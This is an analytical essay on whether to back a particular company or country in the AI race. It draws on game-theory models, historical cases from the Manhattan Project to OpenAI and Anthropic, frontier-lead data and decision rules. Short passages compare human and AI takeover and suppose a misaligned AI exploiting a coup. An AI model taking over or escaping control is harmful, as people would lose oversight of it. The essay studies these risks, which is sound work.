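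The models leave out politics inside countries and companies, treating the United States or Anthropic as a single mind with settled aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to think about elections every four years. A pause might help the country but lose its president the next election, or help a company's founders but turn its investors against them. Real players also differ in how they handle risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with AI models in a repeated game where an unsafe step gained 50% more ground than a safe one, and found that the people's strategies varied more.

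Most of these models, though not Fudenberg and Koh's, have a finishing line. Even in RAND's repeated version, AGI arrives all at once and the game ends. If progress is gradual, the winner of one stage still has to be careful in the next, and a loser can build its own dangerous system later. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause disasters too, both states become less careful, because each benefits less from its own precautions.

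Most of the calculations above assume that each precaution slows a team equally. If the first few barely slow the team and prevent most disasters, even a leader with a careless rival close behind could be fairly safe.

**Leaders that change.** In these games, a player's attitude to danger never changes, but a real leader's could. Suppose a careful company builds a lead of 0.2, and then a government or a new chief executive who sees no danger takes over. The company's safety falls from 0.5 to 0, and the lead that was supposed to let it take precautions now keeps a more careful rival from winning.

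The models also leave out most of what the wrong leader might do with an AI that obeys it. They deal with the risk that the leader will lose control of its AI, so a dictator whose AI works perfectly counts as a safe success. The other competitors may value that outcome at nothing, if their enmity is 1, but in the 2013 model they can't rate it as worse than a disaster.

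## Can advocates choose who leads? The record so far

Game theorists decide in advance which team is careful and which is ahead. People who back a leader in real life have to guess both, as well as who will be running the favoured side when its lead matters. People have backed leaders in nuclear weapons as well as in AI. In five well-known attempts, the favoured side got ahead or was ahead already, but usually either the rival its backers feared wasn't racing or somebody else took charge of the lead.

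### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd and other refugees from Hitler expected Germany to exploit its head start. They wanted to make sure that Hitler wasn't the only one with a bomb, not to give America lasting dominance.

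In June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives three reasons. The bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war. The German arms industry needed the materials and workers for other things. And Werner Heisenberg, the programme's chief scientist, couldn't rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Americans knew none of this. They achieved their first chain reaction six months later, and in its most expensive year their project cost 0.4 percent of GDP.

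America got the bomb first, as the scientists had wanted, but by then they had little say over it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept them out of many decisions about targets and use. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, 70 of them signed a petition by Szilárd. It asked that America use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision personally. Secretary of State James Byrnes kept the petition from reaching Truman, and America bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki weeks later. The Soviet Union caught up in 1949, when it tested a bomb built with the help of stolen American secrets.

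Szilárd and the others had asked the government to run the project from the start, so nobody seized it from them. The government then used the bomb for its own purpose after the original one no longer applied.

A commenter on Belfield's essay thinks that people who say the scientists were wrong to ask are judging with hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons, and that outcome was bad enough to justify acting on a modest chance of it. Belfield largely agrees, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* calls the scientists "surely right" to support the project in 1942, given how little they knew. A reader of that article points out that the Allies had another option. They sabotaged heavy-water production in Norway, which slowed the German programme without advancing the American one, and they could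 have done more of this.

What happened later is harder to defend. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and resigned. Officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling the others why. No other scientist resigned over it, though another commenter says everybody at Los Alamos had access to the same information. Belfield replies that stopping a crash programme is probably harder than not starting one. By 1944 the scientists had given years to the work, and thousands of other people depended on it.

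Belfield guesses that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years, because America would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. He gives the scientists a lot of credit. Roosevelt took more than two years after Einstein's letter to approve the programme, so the letter can't have been enough on its own. But he couldn't have built a bomb without physicists willing to work on it.

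### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, experts at RAND and elsewhere believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. They wanted America to catch up quickly so that it could still retaliate. One of them, Daniel Ellsberg, had written a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944 and later became famous for leaking government secrets.

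They had some good evidence. The Soviets successfully tested a long-range missile in August 1957, fifteen months before the Americans did, and launched the first satellite that October. The Air Force and the CIA predicted several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. But the Army and Navy disagreed, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", had an obvious reason to exaggerate. He was bluffing, and in 1961 American intelligence learned that America had ten times as many long-range missiles as the Soviets.

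The favoured side was ahead all along, and none of the usual routes to a wrong leader applied. The advocates misjudged the two sides' positions and sped up an arms race to close a gap that didn't exist. Belfield estimates that they brought the mass deployment of these missiles forward by about five years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists links that haste to the fact that a president today has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

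Secrecy made the mistake last longer. Ellsberg and his colleagues trusted the frightening estimates partly because they were classified, and Ellsberg later wrote, "My clearances had been my undoing." Officials gave the 1961 correction a classification above Top Secret, so most people who had believed in the missile gap never saw it. The US government didn't slow its missile programme after learning the truth.

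Instead it told the Soviets that it knew. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, a senior American official announced in a speech that there was no missile gap. The Soviets took this as a deliberate humiliation, and within days they exploded the largest bomb in history. Belfield thinks the speech may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. If so, finding out that you are ahead isn't enough to make a race safer, because the outcome also depends on what you do with the information.

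The same mistake may be easier to make with AI, because satellites can photograph missiles but not algorithms. The Bulletin cites the AI specialist Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake AI progress fairly easily and that its rivals might spend heavily trying to match it.

### OpenAI, a counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the most ambitious AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit. They said in their launch announcement that they would work for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

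When Elon Musk sought control of OpenAI's planned for-profit arm in 2017, fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk left the board in 2018. In its charter that year, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

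Control changed hands gradually, mostly because OpenAI needed money. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, capped the first investors' profits at a hundred times what they put in, and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. The non-profit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

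In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public-benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a social mission against profit. Microsoft received about 27 percent. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent and kept the right to appoint the directors. OpenAI says that the mission hasn't changed, the foundation is still in charge, and no charity could have raised the money that AGI will cost. The last claim is probably right, but the founders had hoped that their laboratory wouldn't need investors, and it now depends on them. The 2023 board also had full legal authority over Altman but couldn't use it against the opposition of employees and investors.

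OpenAI's political role has also changed, and the rival it warns about is now usually China. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. The fund supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that its founders think would help China overtake America.

OpenAI's founders partly got what they wanted. OpenAI beat Google to the front and prevented a Google monopoly, which anyone who mainly feared that outcome can call a success. But people who backed OpenAI because it was a non-profit without commercial pressures got a different organisation from the one they had supported. This is the clearest of the five cases of a leader changing from within.

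Disappointment with one AI developer can also lead to another competitor. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Some of OpenAI's researchers left and started Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. People who wanted the right company to lead have therefore created three of the companies now competing at or near the frontier.

### Anthropic's path to the front

The researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021 were alarmed by how fast OpenAI was moving, according to Transformer. They had watched a laboratory change, so they knew more than OpenAI's founders had about how that can happen. They made Anthropic a public-benefit corporation from the start and later gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the right to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. But they also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's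 powers without its consent.

Anthropic described its early strategy in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay it published in March 2023. It wrote that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that it generally kept its research on improving capabilities private to avoid speeding up the field. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. This is evidence of restraint, because Anthropic held back a product for months while OpenAI launched ChatGPT and took the lead in the market.

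Anthropic didn't stay behind the frontier, though. Claude 3 Opus ranked first on Epoch AI's index in February 2024, by a margin that may be too small to mean anything. Anthropic has been first several times since, and Amodei concedes that this speeds up the field. So anyone who gave Anthropic money or years of work in 2021 because it would study frontier models without pushing the frontier ended up backing a company that does both.

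Anthropic has also loosened its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It made the promise in 2023 and dropped the unilateral version in early 2026, arguing that one company's pause would do little good if the others carried on. Its voluntary six-week delay to its next model is evidence in its favor.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares on the stock market, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever. While it was private, Anthropic could look for investors who accepted its mission. It can't choose who buys its shares on an exchange, and those owners may care much more than the founders did about the next quarter's revenue. How far they can change the company depends on how many votes their shares carry and whether the trust's directors will defy them. OpenAI's board found in 2023 that a formal right can give little power in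 a crisis, and Anthropic's trust hasn't faced a comparable test.

**Military use.** Anthropic let the American armed forces use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded in February 2026 that it drop these limits, Amodei refused publicly, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic showed that it could refuse its own government despite serious consequences, but a refusal achieves little when a competitor has a model nearly as good.

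A developer also may not know what its customers are doing. Press reports said that Claude was still running inside Maven, the military's targeting system, when the war on Iran began the next day. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school, and that a human makes the final decision about a strike.

Backers disagree about whether Anthropic is a wrong leader. Its founders still run it, and they say they are doing what they set out to do. But the company has moved away from some of its early commitments, and the government has tried to dictate its terms. These are two of the routes to a wrong leader, though neither has gone as far as it did at OpenAI or in the Manhattan Project.

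### Eleven changes at the top

How long does a company's lead last? Epoch AI lists every model that set a new record on its index, with its maker and release date. Putting these in order gives the following periods in front:

| Company in front | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | June 2024 | 72 |
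| Anthropic | June 2024 | September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | 180 |

Claude Fable 5 then put Anthropic in front, the ninth change of leading company between March 2023 and June 2026. OpenAI retook the lead in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October the two companies were tied at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had broken the tie with a record 174, which was the eleventh change (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

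The lead changed eleven times, but OpenAI held it for 86 percent of the days in the table, Anthropic for 10 percent and Google for 3. Every change was to or from OpenAI.

Some of the changes are also too small to take seriously. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by a third of a point, though the uncertainty in each score was several points. If a new leader must be ahead by at least one point, only six of the first nine changes remain. Recalculating the index can also change who led in the past. In an earlier version of the data, which Epoch AI used to study how long models stay on top, GPT-5.5 Pro was still slightly ahead of Fable 5, so Anthropic hadn't taken the lead in June.

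Other tests rank different models first. In the week Astra came out, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind Fable 5.1. Even on Epoch's own scores, Astra led in mathematics but trailed in software engineering.

Suppose an advocate had picked a random day between March 2023 and June 2025 and backed whichever company led on that day. By these dates, the same company would have led exactly a year later 66 percent of the time. This never happened when Anthropic or Google led, so all of the successes came from backing OpenAI. Always backing OpenAI would have worked 82 percent of the time, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2023.

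A year is a short time for a backer, since building a company takes longer and a campaign for a new law can easily take two or three years. By then the lead may have changed hands several times, so backers can't count on the company they helped being ahead when AI becomes dangerous. The past may be a poor guide to that period, though, because if AI starts to do most of the research, whoever is ahead at that point could pull away and stay ahead.

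### One country, two governments

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Anyone who backed America over China has been right about which country would lead, but the United States has had two governments in that time, with quite different aims.

The case for an American lead became official policy under Joe Biden. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress should worry all Americans. It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. WIRED, as cited by Transformer, traced the October 2022 chip controls to a few officials who had worked together at a Washington think tank and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. After ChatGPT's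 release, more senior officials began to fear that AGI was close and that China might get it first.

When Donald Trump took office in January 2025, his administration kept the idea of a race with China but dropped much of the reasoning behind it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who believes that has little reason to cut off China's supply of chips and good reason to sell American technology everywhere. The administration used the race to justify removing regulations, discouraging states from passing their own, and buying more AI for the armed forces.

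Many of the Trump administration's officials came from a different group of companies. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also financed some of the organisations that influenced Biden's policy. Its account could therefore favour that group over the people who replaced it, though it criticises both for exaggerating the race.

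This change came from within, through an election, and was the easiest of the five to foresee. When Biden's officials imposed the chip controls, they knew that a presidential election was two years away and that the presidency had changed parties in each of the last two elections. They could not have known who would win, but they could have asked how the other party would use a national race with China. Perhaps some did, and decided that the threat from China was worse.

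Defenders of a democratic lead can reply that changes of government are an advantage because they let a country correct its mistakes. Power is already shifting again, as Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Redman, 2026, *Capitol Hill, Impeachment, and Today's History*). This is a good answer as long as AI develops slowly enough for voters to keep up. If a decisive advantage arrived within a few months, the government then in office would hold it and might be able to make sure it never lost another election.

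### Why five regrets prove little about the odds

All five cases are famous, several of them because the people involved regretted them. Stefan, a commenter on Belfield's essay, objected that its two main examples both showed people overestimating a rival, while examples of underestimation got one brief mention. After the war, American experts underestimated the Soviets, expecting them to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb when they took four years. Belfield replied that the essay was meant as a cautionary tale, not as evidence of which mistake is more common. The two examples show that clever, well-meaning people can race when no one is racing against them, but not how often this happens.

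Belfield's other examples don't all support the same conclusion. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and America built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 of their main model in 1956 and made only 93 in total. In the 1970s, after America gave up its biological weapons, the Soviets wrongly assumed it was cheating and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Opponents of racing should take this second example seriously, because America had stopped and its rival raced anyway.

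Successful attempts to put an actor ahead are also harder to notice than failures. If a careful actor takes the lead and uses it well, there is no disaster to investigate, and its backers have no regrets to write about. Even if forty out of fifty such attempts had gone well, a historian looking for cautionary tales would still find ten.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because it includes many failures that people survived but can't include any that would have killed everyone. Past gambles with human extinction will therefore always look better than they were. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between 1/3 and even". If that war had happened, far fewer people would be around to discuss the missile gap, and they would judge it much more harshly.

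Even with a complete list, we would only see one side of each comparison. To judge whether an attempt did harm, we need to know what would have happened without it:

- Without the Manhattan Project, the first bomb might have arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, when countries might have been readier to accept international control. Or the Soviets might have built it first.
- Without the missile gap, America would probably have built its missiles a few years later, but some other scare might have had the same effect.
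- If nobody had founded OpenAI, Google might have developed AI more slowly, with no serious competitor to hurry it. It might also have ended up with the monopoly that OpenAI's founders feared.
- If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or they might have made it faster.
- Without an official story about a race, Washington might have left China's chip supply alone, and American companies might have less of a lead to spend on safety.

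Nobody can observe any of these. Belfield's estimates of ten and five years are the most specific answers available, and they are educated guesses.

A fairer sample would include every attempt that began before a certain date, regardless of outcome. That is nearly possible for AI companies, because few have tried to reach the frontier for the sake of safety. DeepMind's founders worried about dangerous AI from the beginning, sold the company to Google in 2014, and later spent years negotiating unsuccessfully for more independence. Including OpenAI and Anthropic makes three companies. DeepMind belongs to Google, which OpenAI's founders wanted to keep in check. OpenAI has become much more commercial than its founders intended, and Anthropic is still under its founders' control but has just gained many new owners. Three cases are too few for a percentage, and they aren't independent, because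 the founders of the later companies had learned from the earlier ones.

The timing of events within each case is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone chose the cases. Szilárd got a letter to the president in 1939, before the bomb existed, but couldn't get a petition to the president in 1945, after it had been built. In 2017 OpenAI's founders argued on equal terms about who should control it, but by 2023 its board couldn't remove the chief executive. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists strongly opposed building the hydrogen bomb. The government overruled them, and they went on working on it.

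In these cases, the people who started the project had the most influence while it still needed them and had little to show. They lost that influence as the project succeeded and attracted money, staff and official interest. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is the best counterexample, since the company was already very successful. But Anthropic was refusing a customer, whereas Szilárd and OpenAI's board were trying to restrain the project they had helped to build. Anthropic's trust hasn't yet had to try to restrain the company.

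## How to weigh the bet: expected value and robust choice

People who don't know who will lead can choose a strategy in two ways. They can calculate each strategy's *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Or they can look for a *robust* strategy, one that turns out tolerably whoever ends up ahead. Both methods need some estimate of how much better the world would be under one leader than another.

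### How much does it matter who leads?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic comparison of developers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3. In the index, "existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of very powerful AI.

| Developer | Based in | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
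|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, which gives some support to people who want America to lead. But xAI scored lower than two of the three Chinese companies, and someone who backs America can't choose which American company leads. On existential safety, the grade that matters most here, no company scored above a D+.

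The index mostly measures what companies publish and promise. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and a company that works on safety without talking about it will score badly. The ranking also changes quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

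A newer tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents found large differences, with open-weight models doing worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, comparing the two countries' models partly means comparing open models with closed ones.

Governments are harder to grade. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) argues that a Chinese lead would make losing control of AI more likely, for two reasons. Fewer people in China seem to understand the danger deeply. And because America is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. The second reason doesn't depend on China's character and would apply just as well to an American company that came from behind.

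*China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse*, an essay from June 2026, makes the opposite case. China has refused Nvidia's H200 chips although Washington now allows their sale, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. A party obsessed with keeping power would also have strong reason to shut down an AI that threatened to take it. The essay acknowledges that officials under pressure to win might hide a problem, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, and that an engineer who warned the public would probably be punished. China may also have refused the chips because it wants to build its own and doesn't expect superintelligence soon. So we have evidence that Beijing sometimes puts other goals ahead of speed, but none about what either government would do with a dangerous system.

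Some of the disagreement comes from people mixing two arguments. In the discussion of *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one person complains that the same acquaintance has named AI takeover as the main worry about China at one time and Chinese values at another. Another commenter favours an American lead more because it would allow time for safety work than because American values are better. The argument about safety time depends mainly on how long the lead is, and the argument about values depends mainly on who holds it.

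**Seizure of power.** You can't learn much about what happens after a coup by comparing America's values with China's. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that a person who decides to seize power is probably less moral than average. The same goes for an AI that takes over, since its training has probably failed. Some commenters on the essay's LessWrong version still expect a human takeover to be better on average than an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup could also let a misaligned AI take over, because the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to watch it.

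People also compare the wrong leaders. One reader who commented on the June essay preferred the heads of American AI companies to the CCP, but conceded that the US government would probably take charge of such a company first, so the relevant comparison was between the American and Chinese governments.

There is little evidence on how a lead in AI affects the risk of war. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* calls the effect murky, because a large lead might convince the trailing side that fighting is hopeless or might make it desperate enough to fight.

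**Values that last.** The same essay predicts that most people in a future run by the CCP would live fairly well. But a country ruled by a few people has less room for new moral ideas, which might be most of what makes a very long future good. The essay attributes this problem to the system of government rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan does much better on this than the mainland. One commenter still slightly prefers a Chinese-led future, and worries about the Western belief in eternal punishment. Another replied with a survey in which 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. As the second commenter admits, online surveys are a poor guide to such abstract questions. The respondents also won't be the ones instructing a superintelligence.

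The difference between leaders is probably real, but its size is mostly a matter of judgement and also depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a country's own interest from the claim that its victory would be better for the world. Officials in Beijing and Washington could both make the first claim, but at most one of them can be right about the second.

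### How much extra risk is a better leader worth?

Suppose either a good leader, A, or a worse one, B, will end up ahead. A future in which A leads and there is no catastrophe is worth 1, a future in which B leads and there is no catastrophe is worth 0.4, and a catastrophe is worth 0. A has a 70 percent chance of leading, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever leads. These numbers are invented for illustration.

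If there is no catastrophe, the future is worth 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.82 on average. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 percent, so the expected value is 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.656.

Now suppose that a push would raise A's chance of leading to 75 percent. A future without catastrophe would then be worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85. If the push also changes the risk of catastrophe to *r*, it pays when

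(1 − *r*) × 0.85 > 0.656, which means *r* < 0.228.

So the push is worth making if it adds less than about 2.8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A single donor or campaigner will change both A's chance of ending up ahead and the risk of catastrophe by far less, but about the same limit applies in proportion: each percentage point added to A's chance justifies at most 0.6 percentage points of extra risk.

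The answer depends heavily on how bad B is:

| Value of a future led by B | The push pays if risk stays below |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.8% |
| 0.4 | 22.8% |
| 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 25.3% |
| −1 (much worse than a catastrophe) | 36.0% |

A good deal of the disagreement over racing comes from how people value a Chinese-led future. Someone who thinks it would be worse than extinction can consistently accept a very large increase in risk, but someone who values it at 0.8, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a future led by their preferred actor is 1, should accept almost none.

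The calculation so far assumes that the leaders are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, which is unfair to people who back A because it is careful. Suppose A would cause one 14 percent of the time and B 34 percent. The average risk is still 20 percent, but the push now lowers it to 19 percent by making A more likely to lead. The extra haste could raise the risk by about 3.4 points, to 22.4 percent, before the push did more harm than good. That is more than the 2.8 points allowed when the leaders were equally risky, though perhaps by less than backers would expect from such a large difference in carefulness.

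It is also unfair in the other direction, because A may get worse. If there is a 30 percent chance that A becomes no better than B before its lead matters, the push is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 2.3 points of risk.

Forethought asks whether we should prefer a world where America is more likely to beat China but also more likely to slide into dictatorship. The same arithmetic applies. Suppose a merger of American projects would raise America's chance of leading from 70 to 80 percent. Ignoring catastrophe, suppose also that a democratic American lead is worth 1, and that a Chinese lead and an American dictatorship are each worth 0.4. If an American leader would become a dictatorship 5 percent of the time without the merger, the merger raises expected value only if it keeps that chance below 17 percent. I don't know of anyone who has estimated either figure for a real proposal.

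Both sides can end up worse off if each makes this calculation. B's supporters will assign a value of 1 to B and 0.4 to A. If each side then pushes, their efforts may cancel out, leaving A's chance at 70 percent and the risk of catastrophe at, say, 24 percent. The expected value falls from 0.656 to 0.623 by A's accounting, and from 0.464 to 0.441 by B's. Each side had a reason to push only as long as it expected the other not to respond.

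### A favourite, or whoever turns up?

Pushing A competes for money and effort with work that would help under any leader, such as research on detecting dangerous behaviour. Take three possible leaders this time, and let the values already include the risk of catastrophe:

| Strategy | A leads | B leads | C leads | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
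| Neutral work | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The *worst-case rule*, also called maximin, picks the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is neutral work, whose worst outcome is 0.40. The *regret rule* picks the strategy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a strategy falls short of the best one for whoever ends up leading. Neutral work has a regret of 0.05 if A leads, and pushing A has a regret of 0.20 if B or C leads, so this rule also picks neutral work.

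Neither rule needs probabilities. If we do have some, say 50 percent for A and 25 percent each for B and C, neutral work is worth 0.60. Pushing A would be worth 0.525 if it had no effect on who leads, but it is meant to raise A's chance of leading. If it raises that chance to *p*, and B and C split the rest equally, pushing A is worth 0.80*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). This is more than 0.60 when *p* is above about 0.64.

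So the push has to add 14 percentage points to A's chance. Export controls on chips might conceivably do that for a country. One more AI company seems unlikely to have that large an effect, because rivals copy each other and the lead among companies has changed hands often.

### When the strategy changes who leads

Both rules contain a hidden mistake that favours neutral work. Decision theorists divide a problem into acts, which the agent controls, and states, which Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* calls "contingencies beyond her control". The table treats the leader's identity as a state, but it isn't one if pushing A makes A more likely to lead.

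Suppose a push is so effective that A is certain to lead. Pushing then gives a certain 0.80, while neutral work gives 0.60 on average. Yet both rules, applied to the table, still favor neutral work because they include a 0.20 outcome for pushing that can no longer happen.

The expected-value sum avoided this by using a different chance of A leading for each strategy. This approach comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Titelbaum's chapter *Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey's theory improves on Leonard Savage's by covering cases where states depend on acts.

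The regret rule can be repaired too. We need states that really are outside the backer's control, and "how the world would respond to each strategy" will do:

| How the world would respond | Push A | Neutral work | Regret if you push | Regret if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leads either way | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B leads either way | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C leads either way | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
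| The push puts A ahead of B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The push puts A ahead of C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The push backfires, and C leads instead of A | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 |

With only the first five rows, the largest regret is 0.20 from pushing and 0.40 from neutral work, so pushing is the better choice under the regret rule. Adding the last row restores the original result. That row could come about if C stole the model that the push had funded, or if C took fright and put everything it had into catching up. Even if the chance of this is one in a thousand, the row counts in full under the regret rule. A backer who uses the rule can therefore get either answer by deciding which rows are possible, which is the sort of judgement the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

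The worst-case rule still prefers neutral work, as long as C might lead despite the push.

### For and against robust rules

The case for robust choice starts from how little anybody knows. Bradley's *Decision Theory* distinguishes risk, where you know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where you can judge them, and from ignorance, where you know nothing about the states. In between is ambiguity, where you are partly ignorant of the probabilities. Backing an AI leader is surely a case of ambiguity. We know that American companies have been in front since 2023, but not who will be in front at the moment that matters, and calculating to three decimal places can make a guess look like a finding. We also make this choice only once, so bad luck can't even out over repeated tries.

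A further, practical advantage is that people who disagree about whether A or B deserves to lead can still agree on a strategy that does fairly well under both.

But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox view is still that one should choose the option with the highest expected value. The rules that don't use probabilities all give poor results in some cases.

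The worst-case rule ranks strategies only by their worst outcome. By this rule, a strategy worth 0.41 under every leader beats neutral work, even though neutral work is far better if A leads and only 0.01 worse if C does. The rule also can't rank strategies when extinction is possible under all of them, as is normally the case for AI, because their worst cases are then equally bad.

Minimax regret has a stranger fault: adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it recommends. *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, a set of notes on the mathematician John Milnor's axioms, lists this as a failure of "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Suppose the first table of three leaders also included an all-out crash programme for A, worth 1 if A leads and nothing if anyone else does. The crash programme would have a maximum regret of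 0.50, the worst of the three options. But including it raises the maximum regret of neutral work to 0.25, while that of an ordinary push stays at 0.20, so the rule switches from recommending neutral work to recommending the ordinary push.

Treating every possible leader as equally likely doesn't help much either, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. In an example from Gustafsson's *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023), one option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is worth 1 and 7. If the two states are equally likely, the first option has the higher expected value, 5 to 4. If the second state is split into two identical copies and each of the three states gets a chance of one third, the second option wins by 5 to 4. In the same way, listing the possible leaders as "America or China" gives America a chance of one half, while listing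 them as "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or China" gives it three quarters.

It seems most sensible to keep using expected value but to calculate it for a range of guesses. In the example with three leaders, A started at 50 percent and the push needed to add 14 points. If A starts at 20 percent, the push has to add 27 points. If A starts at 80 percent, any improvement is enough. So somebody who is sure that A's chance is no better than even, and that the push can't add more than ten points, can choose neutral work without settling on exact figures. Somebody who thinks A is very likely to lead anyway should lean towards pushing, because there is less to lose from being wrong about B and C. If the answer changes within the range you find believable, you know which number to investigate.

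### The value of waiting

If backers may soon learn something important about A, waiting can be better even when pushing now looks worthwhile.

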